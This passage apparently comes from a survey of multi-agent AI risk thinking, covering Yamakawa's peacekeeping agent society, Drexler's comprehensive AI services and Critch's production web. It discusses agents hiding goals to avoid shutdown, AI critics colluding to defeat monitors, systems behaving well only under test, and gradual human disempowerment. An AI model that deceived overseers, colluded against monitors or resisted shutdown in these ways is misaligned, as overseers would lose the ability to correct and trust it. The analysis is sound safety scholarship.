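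One agent could try to dominate by taking over most of the world's computers, which Takahashi called an outward intelligence explosion. He thought this would be very demanding, because the agent would have to overcome the constraints on both relative advantage and locality. In an inward explosion, the agent would keep improving its own hardware until it was exponentially ahead. Takahashi left open the conditions under which this might happen. At this stage, he also thought that whether the world became multipolar or came under a singleton might depend on designers' ability to limit the tendency of AI systems to acquire resources.

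Most of these constraints concern the gap between one AI system and another, and they offer people much less protection. Takahashi's ecosystem could consist of agents below, at or above the human level. If they are above it, all of them might be far ahead of people even if none is far ahead of the rest. Yudkowsky had made the same point to Hanson. Ruling out a singleton does not settle how the agents would treat each other or people.

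### Peace among machines

At the same session, Yamakawa (2018) argued in *Fundamental consideration on future society with speed tolerances* that society must give AI some authority over people by letting it decide some of the rules, within a certain range. He reasoned that accelerating technology makes relations between people and organisations more complicated, so society has to revise its rules more quickly than before, but people can make only so many decisions in a given time. He considered the design of such an AI's value function, the measure by which it ranks possible outcomes, to be critical.

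In *Peacekeeping Conditions for an Artificial Intelligence Society*, Yamakawa (2019) applied similar reasoning to war. He wrote that institutions such as the United Nations have done some good but have not ended war, and that technology keeps giving more people the means of mass destruction. If people cannot keep the peace themselves, advanced AI might do it for them. AI agents would observe what individuals and groups value, provide them with benefits and arbitrate their conflicts. They would also "persuade and educate" people, which would give the agents a great deal of power.

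Yamakawa set three conditions for this. The AI system must run continuously and stably, it must have a way of intervening that keeps the peace on the basis of common values, and people must be able to agree on at least a minimum of such values. He suggested the UN's Sustainable Development Goals as a candidate for that minimum. He examined only the first condition, arguing that an AI system that has to react quickly and survive damage should consist of many independent agents in different places, but that these agents might then fight one another as people do.

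To find out whether they would, he imagined people sending a group of intelligent agents to an unknown planet to make it habitable. He chose this setting because it is simpler than human society and because readers have no history with either side. The agents build factories that make new agents of any design. They can store a program, restart it later or move it to another body. They all share the same mission and start with plenty of resources.

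Agents come into conflict because each has to break the mission into smaller goals that suit its own task and surroundings. Suppose one team is melting a glacier for water, and another has built a factory on the ice. Both are working to make the planet habitable, and neither has misunderstood its instructions.

The agents also become attached to their local goals. An agent that changed its plans too often would never finish anything, so it has a reason to keep them stable. It also protects its body, because it is of little use if it keeps breaking down. Yamakawa observed that an agent eventually reaches or gives up almost every goal, whereas survival, resources and knowledge are useful for as long as it exists. These goals can therefore come to dominate the others, whatever the original mission was, so instrumental convergence occurs again, even in a group whose members all started with the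 same final goal.

The agents would have no reason to fight if each could be confident that all the others had "socially acceptable goals", meaning goals that serve the common mission and do not in practice clash with anyone else's. Yamakawa saw three obstacles to this confidence. First, communication is unreliable, and a system that keeps working when its connections fail must accept delays in sharing information. Second, agents with different bodies and experience may understand the same goal differently. Third, even when agents understand one another perfectly, checking all their goals for conflicts takes a lot of computation. A thousand agents form 499,500 pairs, and an agent that changes its goals to settle one conflict may create another.

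Agents can avoid some of this trouble by working with others like themselves, since a similar design suggests similar goals. Teams of similar agents cooperate well and do better than mixed ones, so the society gradually sorts itself into uniform groups. Uniformity makes each group vulnerable to changes in its environment, as Yamakawa had described in 2015. The groups also compete for resources. They begin to favour their own members and ignore or block outsiders, and they use resources for attack and defence that should have gone to the planet.

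Yamakawa proposed to prevent this with a "distributed goal management system". Normally, when two agents come into conflict, a third judges how much each one's goal contributes to the mission, and both must accept its decision. In the glacier example, the third agent would decide whether the planet needs the water more than the factory does. If an agent's goals no longer fit the mission and it cannot repair them itself, another agent works out new ones for it.

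Arbitration takes time, so the system also has an emergency response. Each agent monitors its own goals and those of other agents. When agents find a goal that looks dangerous, they suspend the actions that follow from it and may temporarily shut down the agent concerned. Yamakawa compared this to the safety engineering of aircraft. The system must also assign judging and monitoring to agents that can understand the goals in question.

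He thought machines had a better chance of lasting peace than people do. Human death is final, so people cling to life and compete for what sustains it, whereas agents can restart from a stored program. Living things also have to keep up the numbers of their own kind to reproduce, while a factory can build successors of any design. And people have to guess one another's intentions, often from appearance, because they cannot check whether someone means to pursue a stated goal.

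### Good faith and a goal from people

Yamakawa's machine society avoids this guessing largely because he assumed that designers program every agent to act in good faith, so that none of them pretends, lies or betrays. The goal management system relies heavily on this assumption. Without it, an agent could pass every check by reporting harmless goals while pursuing others, and a dishonest arbitrator could favour its own group while claiming to serve the mission.

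Yamakawa's account of how agents develop also suggests why good faith might not last. Agents come to value stable goals, and the system can take those goals away. An agent can restart a stored program, but Yamakawa wrote that nobody needs to do so if the program no longer serves the society. So an agent that wants to continue its work has a reason to appear useful and to hide any goal that might get it shut down. Designers would have to make honesty stronger than this incentive and keep it stronger as the agents learn and design new agents.

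Reading the code of a system that learns from data does not necessarily reveal what it has learned. AI systems might therefore be no easier to inspect than human minds, even if they could read one another's source code, as Yudkowsky had suggested in 2008. Yamakawa knew of this difficulty, since he had told the Future of Life Institute two years earlier that understanding what deep-learning networks learn was an important technological hurdle.

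The other strong assumption is that the agents share a goal that people gave them. This is easy to arrange on the imaginary planet, because the designers want one thing and there are no inhabitants to object. People on Earth disagree about what they want, and even the Sustainable Development Goals include both economic growth and climate action, which can conflict. An arbitrator would have to decide how much of one to give up for the other. Yamakawa thought it pointless for agents to vote on such matters, since a program can make unlimited copies of itself. The only standard left is contribution to the common goal, which helps little when the dispute is about what that goal means.

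The goal may also be wrong, and the system can correct agents that stray from it but not the goal itself. If the designers had defined a habitable planet by its temperature and air but forgotten about poisons in the soil, the agents could cooperate perfectly and still produce a planet that kills its settlers. An agent that noticed the mistake and stopped work might even look like a threat to the peace.

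Since the planet has no inhabitants, the thought experiment cannot show how a peaceful society of machines would treat people. Hanson argued that the machines would respect people's property to protect their own. Yamakawa's agents serve people because their goal requires it, which is better for people as long as the goal is right and the agents keep it. Yamakawa hoped people could raise AI systems rather like foster children, so that the systems would come to share a wide range of human values and become trusted comrades. He did not explain how to tell whether this had succeeded.

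Yamakawa wanted the peacekeeping system to eventually be worldwide and almost autonomous, and he noted its similarity to the friendly "supersingleton" that the philosopher Émile Torres had proposed. With one common goal and binding arbitration, the system could be a singleton in Bostrom's broad sense. Human operators might help to run an early version, and Yamakawa worried that they might impose their own wishes in place of the common values.

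By 2019, Yamakawa had therefore given up part of human control, but he had not concluded that control was impossible. He kept the human aims of control-centred alignment and handed most of the correction to other AI systems, because he expected people to be too slow for it. He still assumed that designers could give the agents a goal and make them honest. He treated an agent's drive to survive as a technical problem, which other agents could manage by arbitration or a temporary shutdown. By 2024, he doubted that people could keep control, and he treated the same drive as a moral reason to recognise AI systems as a new species with dignity and sovereignty.

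## Drexler's comprehensive AI services, 2019 to the present

Drexler doubted that advanced AI needs to consist of machines like those on Yamakawa's imaginary planet, which have bodies to protect and goals they tend to preserve. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019), a report for the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, described how a large set of AI services could do everything people expect of a superintelligence without any single agent that has long-term goals. Drexler called this model comprehensive AI services. The report grew out of documents he had shared with AI safety researchers since December 2016.

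### Intelligence as a service

A service, in Drexler's sense, is a task that a system performs for a client, which may be a person or another program. For example, a translation program serves its readers and may use a narrower service that identifies the language of a text.

Drexler thought people misjudge AI because they use the word "intelligence" for both learning and competence. We call a child intelligent because she learns quickly, and an expert because she already does her job well. Learning and competence are hard to separate in humans, but AI developers separate them routinely. They train a system and then release copies that do the job without learning anything more. The developers can collect the experience of all the copies, such as millions of miles of driving a day, and use it to train the next version.

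A general intelligence can also acquire new abilities. Drexler observed that developing a new ability is itself a task, so a service can do it. A clinic that wanted software to read X-rays could ask a development service, which would clarify the request, then train, test and deliver a system. A set of services that could produce any new service on request would be as general as any single mind. In *The Comprehensive AI Services framework*, a talk at a workshop in Puerto Rico, Drexler (2019) summarized this by saying that the "C" in CAIS (comprehensive AI services) does the work of the "G" in AGI (artificial general intelligence).

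He expected these services to reach superintelligent ability by automating AI research. AI research consists of human tasks, so if AI can eventually do every human task, it can eventually do all AI research. This can happen gradually, with each advance speeding up the work that leads to the next. By 2017 researchers were already using automated search to find better network designs and training methods, although people still had to decide where to search.

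Drexler took the idea of an intelligence explosion as seriously as Yudkowsky did, but he expected it to happen across a whole field of research and saw no need for a program that rewrites itself. He reasoned that if AI did 90% of the work in a research project almost instantly and people did the rest at their usual speed, the project would take a tenth of the time. If AI did 99%, it would take a hundredth. Chip design, training methods and testing are loosely connected jobs. None of them requires a system that can do everything, and combining them in one agent would not make any of them easier.

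The same arithmetic shows why developers might want to remove people from the process, since the last 1% of the work would take nearly all the time. Drexler replied that people do not have to approve every new algorithm. They can allocate resources and monitor basic research from outside without slowing it down. They need to be closely involved in turning the research into products, but their involvement is useful at that stage because the products are supposed to give them what they want. He did not work out what monitoring the basic research would require.

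### Tasks that end

Drexler accepted Bostrom's orthogonality thesis and found it reassuring, because it implies that even a highly intelligent system can have the goal of translating one page quickly and cheaply. That task ends with the page, unlike the task of Bostrom's sand-counter, which always has more sand to count. Extra computers and defences against shutdown would not improve the translation. A system that spent effort on them would be slower and more expensive, so training for quality and efficiency should discourage it. The translator could know a great deal about history, psychology and chemistry and use that knowledge only to translate.

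Limits on time and resources weaken instrumental convergence but don't remove it. Even a system with a one-hour job is more likely to finish if nobody switches it off during that hour, and a system with a five-year job has a reason to survive for five years. The limits also have to be part of the goal the system learned, which a deadline in its instructions does not guarantee. Drexler thought it natural that organisations using AI services would still pursue money and power.

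### Building a hospital

Drexler's main example of a large task is engineering design, and he later mentioned building factories and developing drugs. Building a hospital would follow the same pattern.

Suppose a city wants a hospital with 300 beds. One service discusses needs with doctors, patients and officials, and another turns the answers into a technical specification with a budget and an opening date. Design services then generate thousands of plans and discard nearly all of them after simulating how each would work, including how long it would take to get a patient from an ambulance to an operating theatre.

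Other services criticise the plans that remain. One looks for ways infections could spread, another checks the costs, and a third examines how the building might fail in a flood. Services trained to predict what people approve of can point out problems that nobody thought to mention, such as a psychiatric ward without daylight.

The services can drop every plan that another plan beats on at least one measure and matches on all the rest, which is the economists' test of Pareto optimality. They then explain the trade-offs between the remaining plans, and the city council chooses. People disagree about how many extra minutes in an ambulance are worth saving a million dollars, and the services do not have to decide that.

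After the council has chosen a plan, separate services order the steel, schedule the cranes and manage the contractors, each with its own budget and deadline. Monitoring services compare the work with the plan and report to the council, which can change the plan. Drexler (2025) argued in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* that openness to correction is no special problem in such an arrangement, because any sensible plan includes ways of revising it.

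The council is in charge only if the advice it gets is honest. Suppose the design service's best plan would bring the city a benefit of 100. The council has a 50% chance of accepting the plan if it hears about the flood risk and a 90% chance if it does not. If developers reward the service for the benefit the city actually receives, it earns an average of 50 by disclosing the risk and 90 by hiding it. Drexler proposed to reward the benefit a plan would bring *if the council accepts it*. The reward is then 100 in both cases, so the service gains nothing by hiding the risk.

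Developers would have to apply this rule carefully, because a service scored by the average result of the plans clients accept could raise its average by discouraging cities with difficult sites, much as a surgeon judged only on completed operations might turn away the sickest patients. Drexler also expected that when developers compete for customers, appealing advice would often beat good advice, just as false news often attracts more attention than true news. He thought the leading concern as the technology advanced would probably be people using AI to deceive others for profit or power.

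Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2019) describes another thinker's related worry, which Drexler did not specifically discuss. AI services may naturally be better at measurable aims, such as profit or clicks, than at vague ones, such as giving readers something valuable. In a hospital, they might help a contractor cut costs far more than they help patients get kind treatment. On this view, one task of safety research is to make AI as good at vague social aims as it will naturally be at raising profits.

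### Would agents win anyway?

The writer Gwern Branwen had argued in 2016 that AI systems which only give advice would lose out to systems that act, because an agent that does not wait for a person to approve each step is faster and cheaper. An agent may also learn better, since it can choose which data to collect and how to use its computing time. The AI researcher Richard Ngo discussed the services model with Drexler several times. In Thinking Complete's *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), he called the ideas important but was sceptical about many of the conclusions.

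Suppose the hospital project involves 1,000 decisions and an AI system needs a minute for each, about 17 hours in all. If each decision also waits ten minutes for a person's approval, the total rises to nearly eight days. If people approve only the ten most important decisions, the approvals add less than two hours.

Drexler answered the competition argument by similarly distinguishing tactical from strategic decisions. He expected people to hand over tactical decisions, such as guiding a missile or trading shares, where speed can decide the outcome. Strategic decisions usually leave more time, and a system that can make excellent decisions can also offer people excellent options. People can also take their time planning a strategy that includes a very quick response, as American nuclear strategy does. Drexler also expected senior decision-makers to keep their authority unless someone forced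 them out.

This argument is more convincing for presidents and company boards than for everyone else. Someone who just wants to get richer may gladly give an AI system a bank account and very general instructions. Whoever makes the 990 decisions that nobody checks also has a good deal of influence over what the other ten look like when they reach the council.

Services might also combine into something that acts like a single agent. Drexler thought the case for assuming this was very weak, and he used decision theory to explain why. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent whose choices meet certain reasonable conditions acts as if it were maximising the expected value of some numerical measure, called its utility function. A group of such agents need not do so. Suppose three services vote on hospital designs A, B and C, and rank them as follows:

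- A above B above C
- B above C above A
- C above A above B

The group prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, each by two votes to one. No utility function can produce this result, because A would need a higher number than B, B a higher one than C, and C a higher one than A.

However, a group that is inconsistent in this way can still be dangerous. Companies and armies contain people who disagree, yet they still seek money and territory. Drexler himself listed the conditions for avoiding agent-like behaviour among the topics that needed further study.

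Hanson asked in 2019 how "lumpy" AI services would be, meaning whether ability would come in many small pieces from many suppliers or in a few large ones. In his debate with Yudkowsky he had expected small pieces. If translating, designing hospitals and keeping accounts require mostly different data and methods, a different firm can lead in each. But if one large model does all three better than any specialist, most of the world's services may come from its owner. These services would still have separate names and contracts, but a fault in the model could affect all of them, and the owner would have great power over everyone who relied on them.

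### Why many systems need not collude

Critics and monitors are of little use if they collude with the systems they check. One objector told Drexler that splitting AI into services would either lose what makes intelligence powerful or put so much of it into one service that the whole alignment problem would reappear there. Drexler replied that his argument about collusion does not assume any limit on how intelligent the systems are.

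Drexler made that argument in the 2019 report and published it again in 2022 and 2025. He says it is much older, and that the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky urged him to publish it in about 1990. Drexler asked what conditions would make joining forces against people a losing strategy for superintelligent systems, even completely selfish ones. Many researchers assumed that such systems would join forces.

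| Collusion is easier if | Collusion is harder if | What developers can do |
|---|---|---|
| Only a few systems have to take part | Many systems have to take part | Ask several systems for proposals and several for criticism |
| It works even when some refuse | One refusal is enough to ruin it | Let any critic raise the alarm |
| The systems have similar histories and aims | Their histories differ and their aims conflict | Reward critics for finding faults in proposals |
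| They can communicate freely | They have few channels of communication | Connect systems only where the work requires it |
| They deal with each other repeatedly and see the results | Each acts once and sees little | Use fixed models that do not remember earlier problems |
| They all know that these conditions hold | They know little about their situation | Give each system only the information its task requires |

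If the hospital's design service wanted to hide a weakness in the foundations, it would need every critic to keep quiet, but it couldn't talk to them or find out who they are. If there were 20 critics and each had a 10% chance of reporting the weakness, the chance that they would all keep quiet would be 0.9²⁰, or about 12%.

The calculation assumes that the critics decide independently, and independence matters just as much for honest mistakes. If three reviewers each miss a fault 10% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated, all three miss it in 0.1³ = 0.1% of cases. Now add a 5% chance that the fault falls into a blind spot they all share. The chance that all three miss it becomes

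0.05 + 0.95 × 0.001 ≈ 5.1%.

This is about fifty times higher, and extra reviewers barely reduce it. Even ten reviewers would all miss the fault about 5% of the time. Halving the chance of a shared blind spot roughly halves the risk, so choosing reviewers who differ from one another helps far more than adding reviewers.

If AI systems want to deceive people, a common plan has the same effect as a shared blind spot. The usual objection to Drexler is that 20 systems far cleverer than people will find a way to cooperate if they would all gain from it. They might not need to communicate, because each could work out what the others were likely to do. Yudkowsky made much the same argument against Hanson in 2008.

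Drexler answered that examples of arrangements that fail do not refute him, because he only has to show that some practical arrangements work. Anyone who rejects the whole approach has to show that they all fail. He is right about the logic, but developers need to know which arrangements work before they rely on one. They may not be able to find out by testing, because systems clever enough to collude in secret may also be clever enough to behave well during a test.

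Current practice also makes some of his conditions harder to meet. The post *Collusion is just cooperation that you don't like* points out that developers train AI agents to coordinate efficiently on coding projects too large for any one of them. Such agents are often similar, communicate freely and work together repeatedly, which are three of the factors that Drexler listed as making collusion easier.

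### Language models and general-purpose agents

OpenAI published its first paper on the language model GPT-2 a month after Drexler's report came out. Four years later, in *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, Drexler wrote that the technology had developed very differently from what he had anticipated, but that it fitted his abstract model of how people develop and organise AI quite well. But critics in the discussion of *Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, a 2023 post, said that GPT-4 was more unified than Drexler's writing would lead readers to expect, and one of them thought that Yudkowsky's forecasts from 2017 had held up better.

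Drexler's "open agency" model, also from 2023, adapts the idea of services to language models. An open agency is an organisation in which some AI systems propose plans and others criticise them, carry out limited tasks or monitor the results, while people guide the whole process. Language models suit the job of proposing plans because they can produce many different ones on request, and people can discard most of them. Drexler stressed that these are roles, and that one large model could in principle fill all of them.

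This lets his organisational scheme still work with general-purpose models. But if copies of one model design the hospital, criticise the design and monitor the construction, they will tend to share blind spots, so 5% may be optimistic. The council could use models from different companies, if several companies had good enough ones. Even then, models trained on much the same text may share some weaknesses.

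Drexler, in *About the Author*, gives his current post as senior research fellow at RAND Europe, a policy research institute. His recent essays, in a series called *AI Prospects*, deal as much with international security as with AI. In January 2025 he argued that guaranteeing a superintelligent system's good behaviour would not be enough for safety, because somebody else could still build a dangerous one, and that people therefore need defences that hold up against hostile AI. Yamakawa had feared in 2017 that defences would lag behind weapons, but Drexler thought that defenders with superintelligent services could prepare before dangerous agents existed and give themselves far greater resources.

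Building such defences on a large scale would require rival powers to cooperate. In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, Drexler argued that AI gives them a reason to, because it could increase the resources available to everyone perhaps a thousandfold. Suppose two rivals each hold half of today's resources and value every doubling of their own resources equally. If they share a thousandfold increase equally, each gets about ten doublings. If one of them seizes 90% of the total, it gets less than one extra doubling. Trying to seize that share makes sense only if the risk of losing the whole increase is below about 8%. This calculation covers only the desire for wealth. A country may still want the larger share because it fears what a rival would do with it, which is why Drexler also wants defences that each side can verify.

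In *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything*, Drexler (November 2025) returned to the question of whether AI systems will have goals of their own. He argues that evolution gave animals a drive to survive because animals without one left no descendants, whereas developers select models for useful work, much as breeders selected useful dogs, and not for the models' own survival. He concedes in a footnote that AI systems can still become self-preserving through reinforcement learning, through imitating the people whose writing they learn from, or through economic pressure. Drexler considers these risks easier to deal with than an inborn drive, because they depend on choices that developers and governments can change. He worries more about systems that become so good at pleasing people that they damage people's judgement and values.

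The post *Ability to solve long horizon tasks correlates with wanting* argues the opposite, that a system good at long tasks will tend to behave as if it wants things. To finish building a hospital despite strikes, shortages and bad weather, a system has to keep finding new ways to reach the same result. A system can write a plan without wanting anyone to carry it out, but this does not show that it could carry out a long project without wanting anything.

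Companies now offer general-purpose agents that plan and carry out long tasks with little supervision, much as Branwen predicted. In 2019 Drexler had argued that agents with general intelligence would offer "no compelling value" beyond what services could provide. He meant systems that transform themselves and pursue open-ended goals, and most of today's agents work on assigned tasks. Drexler therefore presents their spread as support for his view, and he adds that many combine several models and tools. But a customer can assign a task as broad as "run my business", and an agent that does this for years is close to the kind of system he hoped people could do without. Strange Cities' *How (and why) to read Drexler on AI*, a sympathetic guide, includes when people would want agents among the questions he has left open.

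Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, describes Drexler's approach as a move from single systems to an ecology. In *Import AI 441*, Clark (2026) also expects the internet to become a "predator-prey ecology" of people, AI agents and other programs. Takahashi similarly describes an ecosystem, but its agents are practically impossible to switch off, while Drexler writes of a pool of resources that people can keep rearranging.

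In the 2019 report, Drexler wrote that some AI systems, including Hanson's ems, should count morally as persons, and that failing to treat them as such would risk grave harm. He rejected the idea that human safety would require enslaving these persons or preventing them from existing. He argued that humans and computational persons could live together under laws that restricted both as little as possible, if people had strong enough security services. In his account, this coexistence depends on people first having superintelligent services they can steer.

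## Critch's account of harm from many interacting AI systems, 2020 to the present

In Drexler's example, a city gets a good hospital if every AI service does its job and tells the truth. Critch thinks that in a world full of such services, competition between their owners might still make the Earth uninhabitable, even if each system did more or less what its owner wanted.

Critch has a doctorate in mathematics from the University of California, Berkeley, and used to trade stocks by algorithm in New York. He now runs the company Encultured AI and spends about a day a week at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI. He and the AI researcher David Krueger described how many interacting AI systems could cause harm in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), which Critch had begun drafting by 2018.

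### Changes that nobody can stop

Critch and Krueger call an AI technology "prepotent" if it would change the Earth at least as much as humanity has, and if no group of people could then stop or reverse the change, even if they all agreed to try. People might still be able to influence the direction of the change.

A prepotent technology need not be superintelligent. A virus can kill an animal simply by copying itself faster than the immune system can respond, and machines that multiplied fast enough might overwhelm civilisation in the same way. Critch and Krueger avoided starting from Bostrom's superintelligence because his argument that it would be unstoppable relies on instrumental convergence, which assumes that AI systems behave roughly like rational agents.

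Critch and Krueger expected a prepotent technology to kill people unless somebody took great care to prevent it. Humans need air, water, food and temperatures within narrow limits, while machines can already work on Mars. If survival depends on ten such conditions, and an unplanned transformation of the Earth has an independent 90% chance of leaving each one intact, the chance that all ten remain intact is about 35%. Critch and Krueger asked why anyone should take such a risk instead of building useful AI that people can still stop.

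Like Takahashi in 2018, Critch and Krueger used the internet as an example of something hard to shut down. They added that switching off a faulty AI system might be politically impossible if a country's food distribution relied on it.

### One person and one system, or many of each

Critch and Krueger describe the use of AI as delegation and distinguish four cases by the number of people (or united organisations) and the number of AI systems. Stock trading can illustrate all four.

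| Case | Example | What has to go right |
|---|---|---|
| Single/single | One investor uses one trading program | The program does what the investor wants |
| Single/multi | One investor uses a dozen programs | The programs do not work against each other |
| Multi/single | Two hundred investors share one program | The investors settle what the program should do |
| Multi/multi | Thousands of investors use thousands of programs | The market as a whole stays stable |

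Most technical research on AI safety had dealt with one person and one system. Critch and Krueger agreed that this case comes first, since nobody is likely to manage many AI systems without being able to manage one. But they did not expect the simple case to last. Once a powerful system works, outsiders want a share in controlling it, and its creators may disagree about how to use it. The creators can also make money by selling copies, and rivals try to reproduce the system.

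Solving the simple case can therefore cause trouble. If researchers discover how to make an AI system obey its owner, thousands of owners will soon have one, and nobody will have studied how thousands of obedient systems affect each other. The discovery would still help researchers working on the harder cases, but companies may sell products based on it before that research is finished. Society usually corrects such mistakes through experience, but it could not do so after human extinction.

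Critch and Krueger found precedents for both hope and worry. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which banned chemicals that damage the ozone layer, only 14 years after scientists discovered the damage. But competing trading algorithms helped cause the "flash crash" of American share prices on 6 May 2010, and in the First World War generals sent soldiers against machine guns with outdated tactics. Critch and Krueger did not predict which precedent AI would follow, but they argued for working on the harder cases before solutions are needed.

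One of their scenarios contains the main idea of Critch's later work. Autonomous corporations replace human ones, first in finance and manufacturing and then in mining and forestry, until they can run and expand an economy without people. People then have nothing to trade that the corporations need. The machine economy as a whole could be prepotent even if no single corporation was, and nobody in particular would have been responsible for making it safe.

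### The production web

Critch (2021) turned this scenario into a story in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. Several companies sell software that helps managers make profitable decisions. The software turns out to be good enough to replace the managers, and firms that keep human managers fall behind. Highly automated firms in construction, materials and energy begin to trade mostly with each other, because they can agree on deals faster than any firm run by humans. Soon this "production web" no longer needs anything from companies outside it.

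One of the firms develops software that also does engineering, including upgrading the management software. The human workers leave with generous payments. Goods become very cheap and almost everyone is pleased. Human banks are too slow for the firms, so the firms switch to digital currencies, and regulators lose the records they need to track them. The firms' own boards can no longer tell whether the companies serve people or merely keep them content. Nobody can win an antitrust case against the firms, because the courts look for harm to consumers and consumers are better off than ever.

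By the time people are certain that the firms' objectives are incompatible with human survival, the factories are well defended and everyone depends on them for basic needs. The firms keep using up farmland, drinking water and oxygen until people can no longer survive.

Critch then retold the story with different details but the same ending. In one version, software replaces the engineers before the managers. In another, banks automate themselves and governments demand detailed reports. Countries with looser rules attract the firms and boom, so the stricter countries relax their rules or lose importance. In the fastest version, automated trading organisations cover the Earth with factories little more than a year after a software release.

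Critch defines a robust agent-agnostic process as one that tends to reach the same outcome regardless of which participants carry out which steps. His example is a group of friends walking to a restaurant. If one of them stops to look in a shop window, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. Different friends may lead at different times, but the group still arrives. It may be easier to keep one friend away from the restaurant by changing the whole group's plan than by persuading that friend to leave the group.

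Competition keeps the production web going, because a firm that stays slow loses business to a faster one, no matter who runs them. Closing one firm or correcting one AI system would not end that competition. Critch therefore wanted both AI systems with strong preferences against harming humanity and ways of doing business that put less pressure on firms to produce whatever the consequences. He did not think every process driven by competition is bad, and he approved of a proposal to make private regulators compete to find good ways of controlling AI.

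Wars can start in the same way. Suppose two countries each use AI to watch for attacks, and each has promised to answer an attack with total destruction. One system malfunctions and falsely reports an attack. Everyone dies if retaliation is automatic, or if human officers make the final decision but have orders to retaliate whenever the system reports an attack. Better sensors would make the accident less likely, but Critch partly blames the practice of deterring large threats with large threats.

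Critch acknowledged that much of this was not new. In 2016, the writer Scott Alexander had described an "ascended economy," a network of companies that runs without people and gradually stops serving them. Critch added the question of which features of the story stay the same when the participants change.

### How much a slower firm loses

A simple calculation shows how human approval could disappear without anyone deciding to abolish it. Suppose two firms start out equal. One waits for people to approve its important decisions and grows by 5% a quarter, while the other does not wait and grows by 8%. After *n* quarters, the slower firm's share of their combined size is

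1.05ⁿ / (1.05ⁿ + 1.08ⁿ).

This falls from 50% to about 36% in five years and to about a quarter in ten.

After ten years the slower firm is seven times its original size, so its owners are much richer, as Hanson's investors were. But the other firm is now about three times the slower firm's size and can outbid it for anything in limited supply, such as land or water. Automated factories may outbid food producers for land in the same way if they can use it more profitably.

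The slower firm's board will probably not wait ten years. If it drops human approval after five, both firms grow at 8% and their shares stay at 36% and 64%. Had both firms kept human approval, each would still have half. Both boards might have preferred that, but neither could rely on the other to keep it. A single firm that refuses to wait can undo an agreement to be careful, much as one honest critic was enough to stop a conspiracy between AI systems in Drexler's hospital.

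The result depends heavily on how much approval slows growth. If it reduced growth from 8% to 7.9%, the slower firm would still have 49% after ten years, and its board would have little reason to give up approval. Even with the larger gap, the process is fairly slow. If a court closed the faster firm and a new firm a tenth of the careful firm's size appeared with the same methods, it would need about 20 years to catch up. Governments might do a good deal in that time, but they would have far less time in Critch's fastest story, where the automated organisations outgrow everything else within months.

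### Would good AI advisers prevent it?

In the discussion below the post, Christiano, who had described his own scenario of gradual loss of control in 2019, asked why the shareholders in the production web die if the AI systems work for them. He argued that a firm can produce as efficiently as its rivals and still give its owners the proceeds. If food and oxygen ran short, he wrote, an AI system that served people would put as much effort into securing supplies as into building factories. Long before that, an automated chief executive that acted in the shareholders' interests would explain to the board what was happening.

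Christiano also thought that protecting people would cost very little. He imagined someone who reinvests 95% of their income when the average is 99%, and estimated that their share of the economy would fall by about half while the economy grew 10,000-fold. If growth is proportional to the amount reinvested, the loss is closer to a third. People who owned a reasonable share at the start could therefore live well for a very long time without falling far behind.

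Critch replied that the automated executive does meet the board at first. The board then notices that the meetings slow the company down and tells the executive to act without meeting. The executive warns that its decisions will match the board's wishes less closely, and the board tells it to go ahead. Every board wishes all the others would stop delegating in this way, but the boards never reach an agreement.

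Critch considers this executive fairly well aligned, since it follows its instructions and gives honest warnings. Christiano replied that a system that keeps its owners happy day to day while leading them towards their deaths is a standard example of misalignment. Part of the disagreement is only about what "alignment" means. Critch treats it as a matter of degree and warned against rounding "almost perfect" up to "perfect", because 0.9999 multiplied by itself a million times is practically zero. But small errors accumulate like that only if nobody corrects them, so a lot depends on whether the board still holds some meetings at which it could do so.

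Another participant suggested two AI systems whose goals are 90% human welfare and 10% control of resources. Suppose that a system which expands costs people one unit of welfare and takes ten units of resources from the other. Its score changes by

0.9 × (−1) + 0.1 × 10 = +0.1,

whatever the other system does, so both expand. Their gains and losses of resources cancel out, people lose two units of welfare, and each system ends up with a score of −1.8. Both would have done better by agreeing not to expand. The same participant doubted that advanced systems would fall into this trap, because a system that acted only as its owner would approve would not start such a contest, and one that was bad at making agreements would probably be bad at acquiring resources too.

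The AI researcher Vanessa Kosoy made a broader version of this objection, arguing that if each AI system really serves its owner, the owners can ask their systems to work out how to cooperate. Critch answered that AI systems would be better at agreeing on simple goals, such as producing more, than on complicated ones, such as safeguarding human values. Christiano asked for an example. He could not see why the American and Chinese makers of a product would cooperate better than the United States and China do, since a firm that gave its methods away would lose to one that sold them. Critch suggested that two monopolies might charge each other less if both gained. This example shows that firms can cooperate, but not that they would find it harder to agree to keep their customers alive.

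Carl Shulman, another AI risk researcher, thought governments would intervene. The United States, its allies and China account for most of the world economy and an even larger share of the AI industry. They regulate companies for much weaker reasons than preventing everyone's death, and they have avoided destroying each other with nuclear weapons. Leaders with honest AI advisers would learn that they were about to die along with everyone else. Shulman granted that the two powers might knowingly take enormous risks, but thought most of the danger would disappear if each AI system were reasonably well aligned with its owner.

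Critch put the chance at 10% or more that two or more cultures would race each other into extinction this century by progressively giving up control over their technology. He put the chance of a takeover by a single power at most at about 3%. Both estimates were well below what he would have given three years earlier, because computer scientists had begun to talk more openly about harmful outcomes and governments were pressing to regulate technology companies.

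Critch and Christiano both accepted that the production web requires AI systems that serve their owners imperfectly and owners who fail to agree on slowing down. Critch agreed with Rohin Shah, who summarised the story for his *Alignment Newsletter*, that fixing either failure would make it implausible. Christiano thought it would be easier to improve the AI systems. Critch expected companies to pay for that anyway, because they want their products to work, and he wanted more researchers to study cooperation. His case shows why owners under pressure might accept systems that are less aligned than they could be, but it does not show that aligned systems would fail to save their owners.

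### Losing influence by degrees

In *TASRA* (2023), Critch and the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell classified large-scale risks to society by whether anyone intends the harm and, if so, what kind of intention it is. Researchers in cooperative AI later classified the risks from interacting AI systems in more detail. But the best-known successor to the production web came from another group, which included Krueger.

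Kulveit and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose their influence over society without any AI system seizing power. People currently influence large institutions by voting and choosing what to buy, and also because the institutions need them. A government that depends on taxes from wages and on soldiers who will obey orders has to keep workers and soldiers reasonably satisfied, even without elections. If AI does the work and the fighting, the government no longer has that reason to keep them satisfied.

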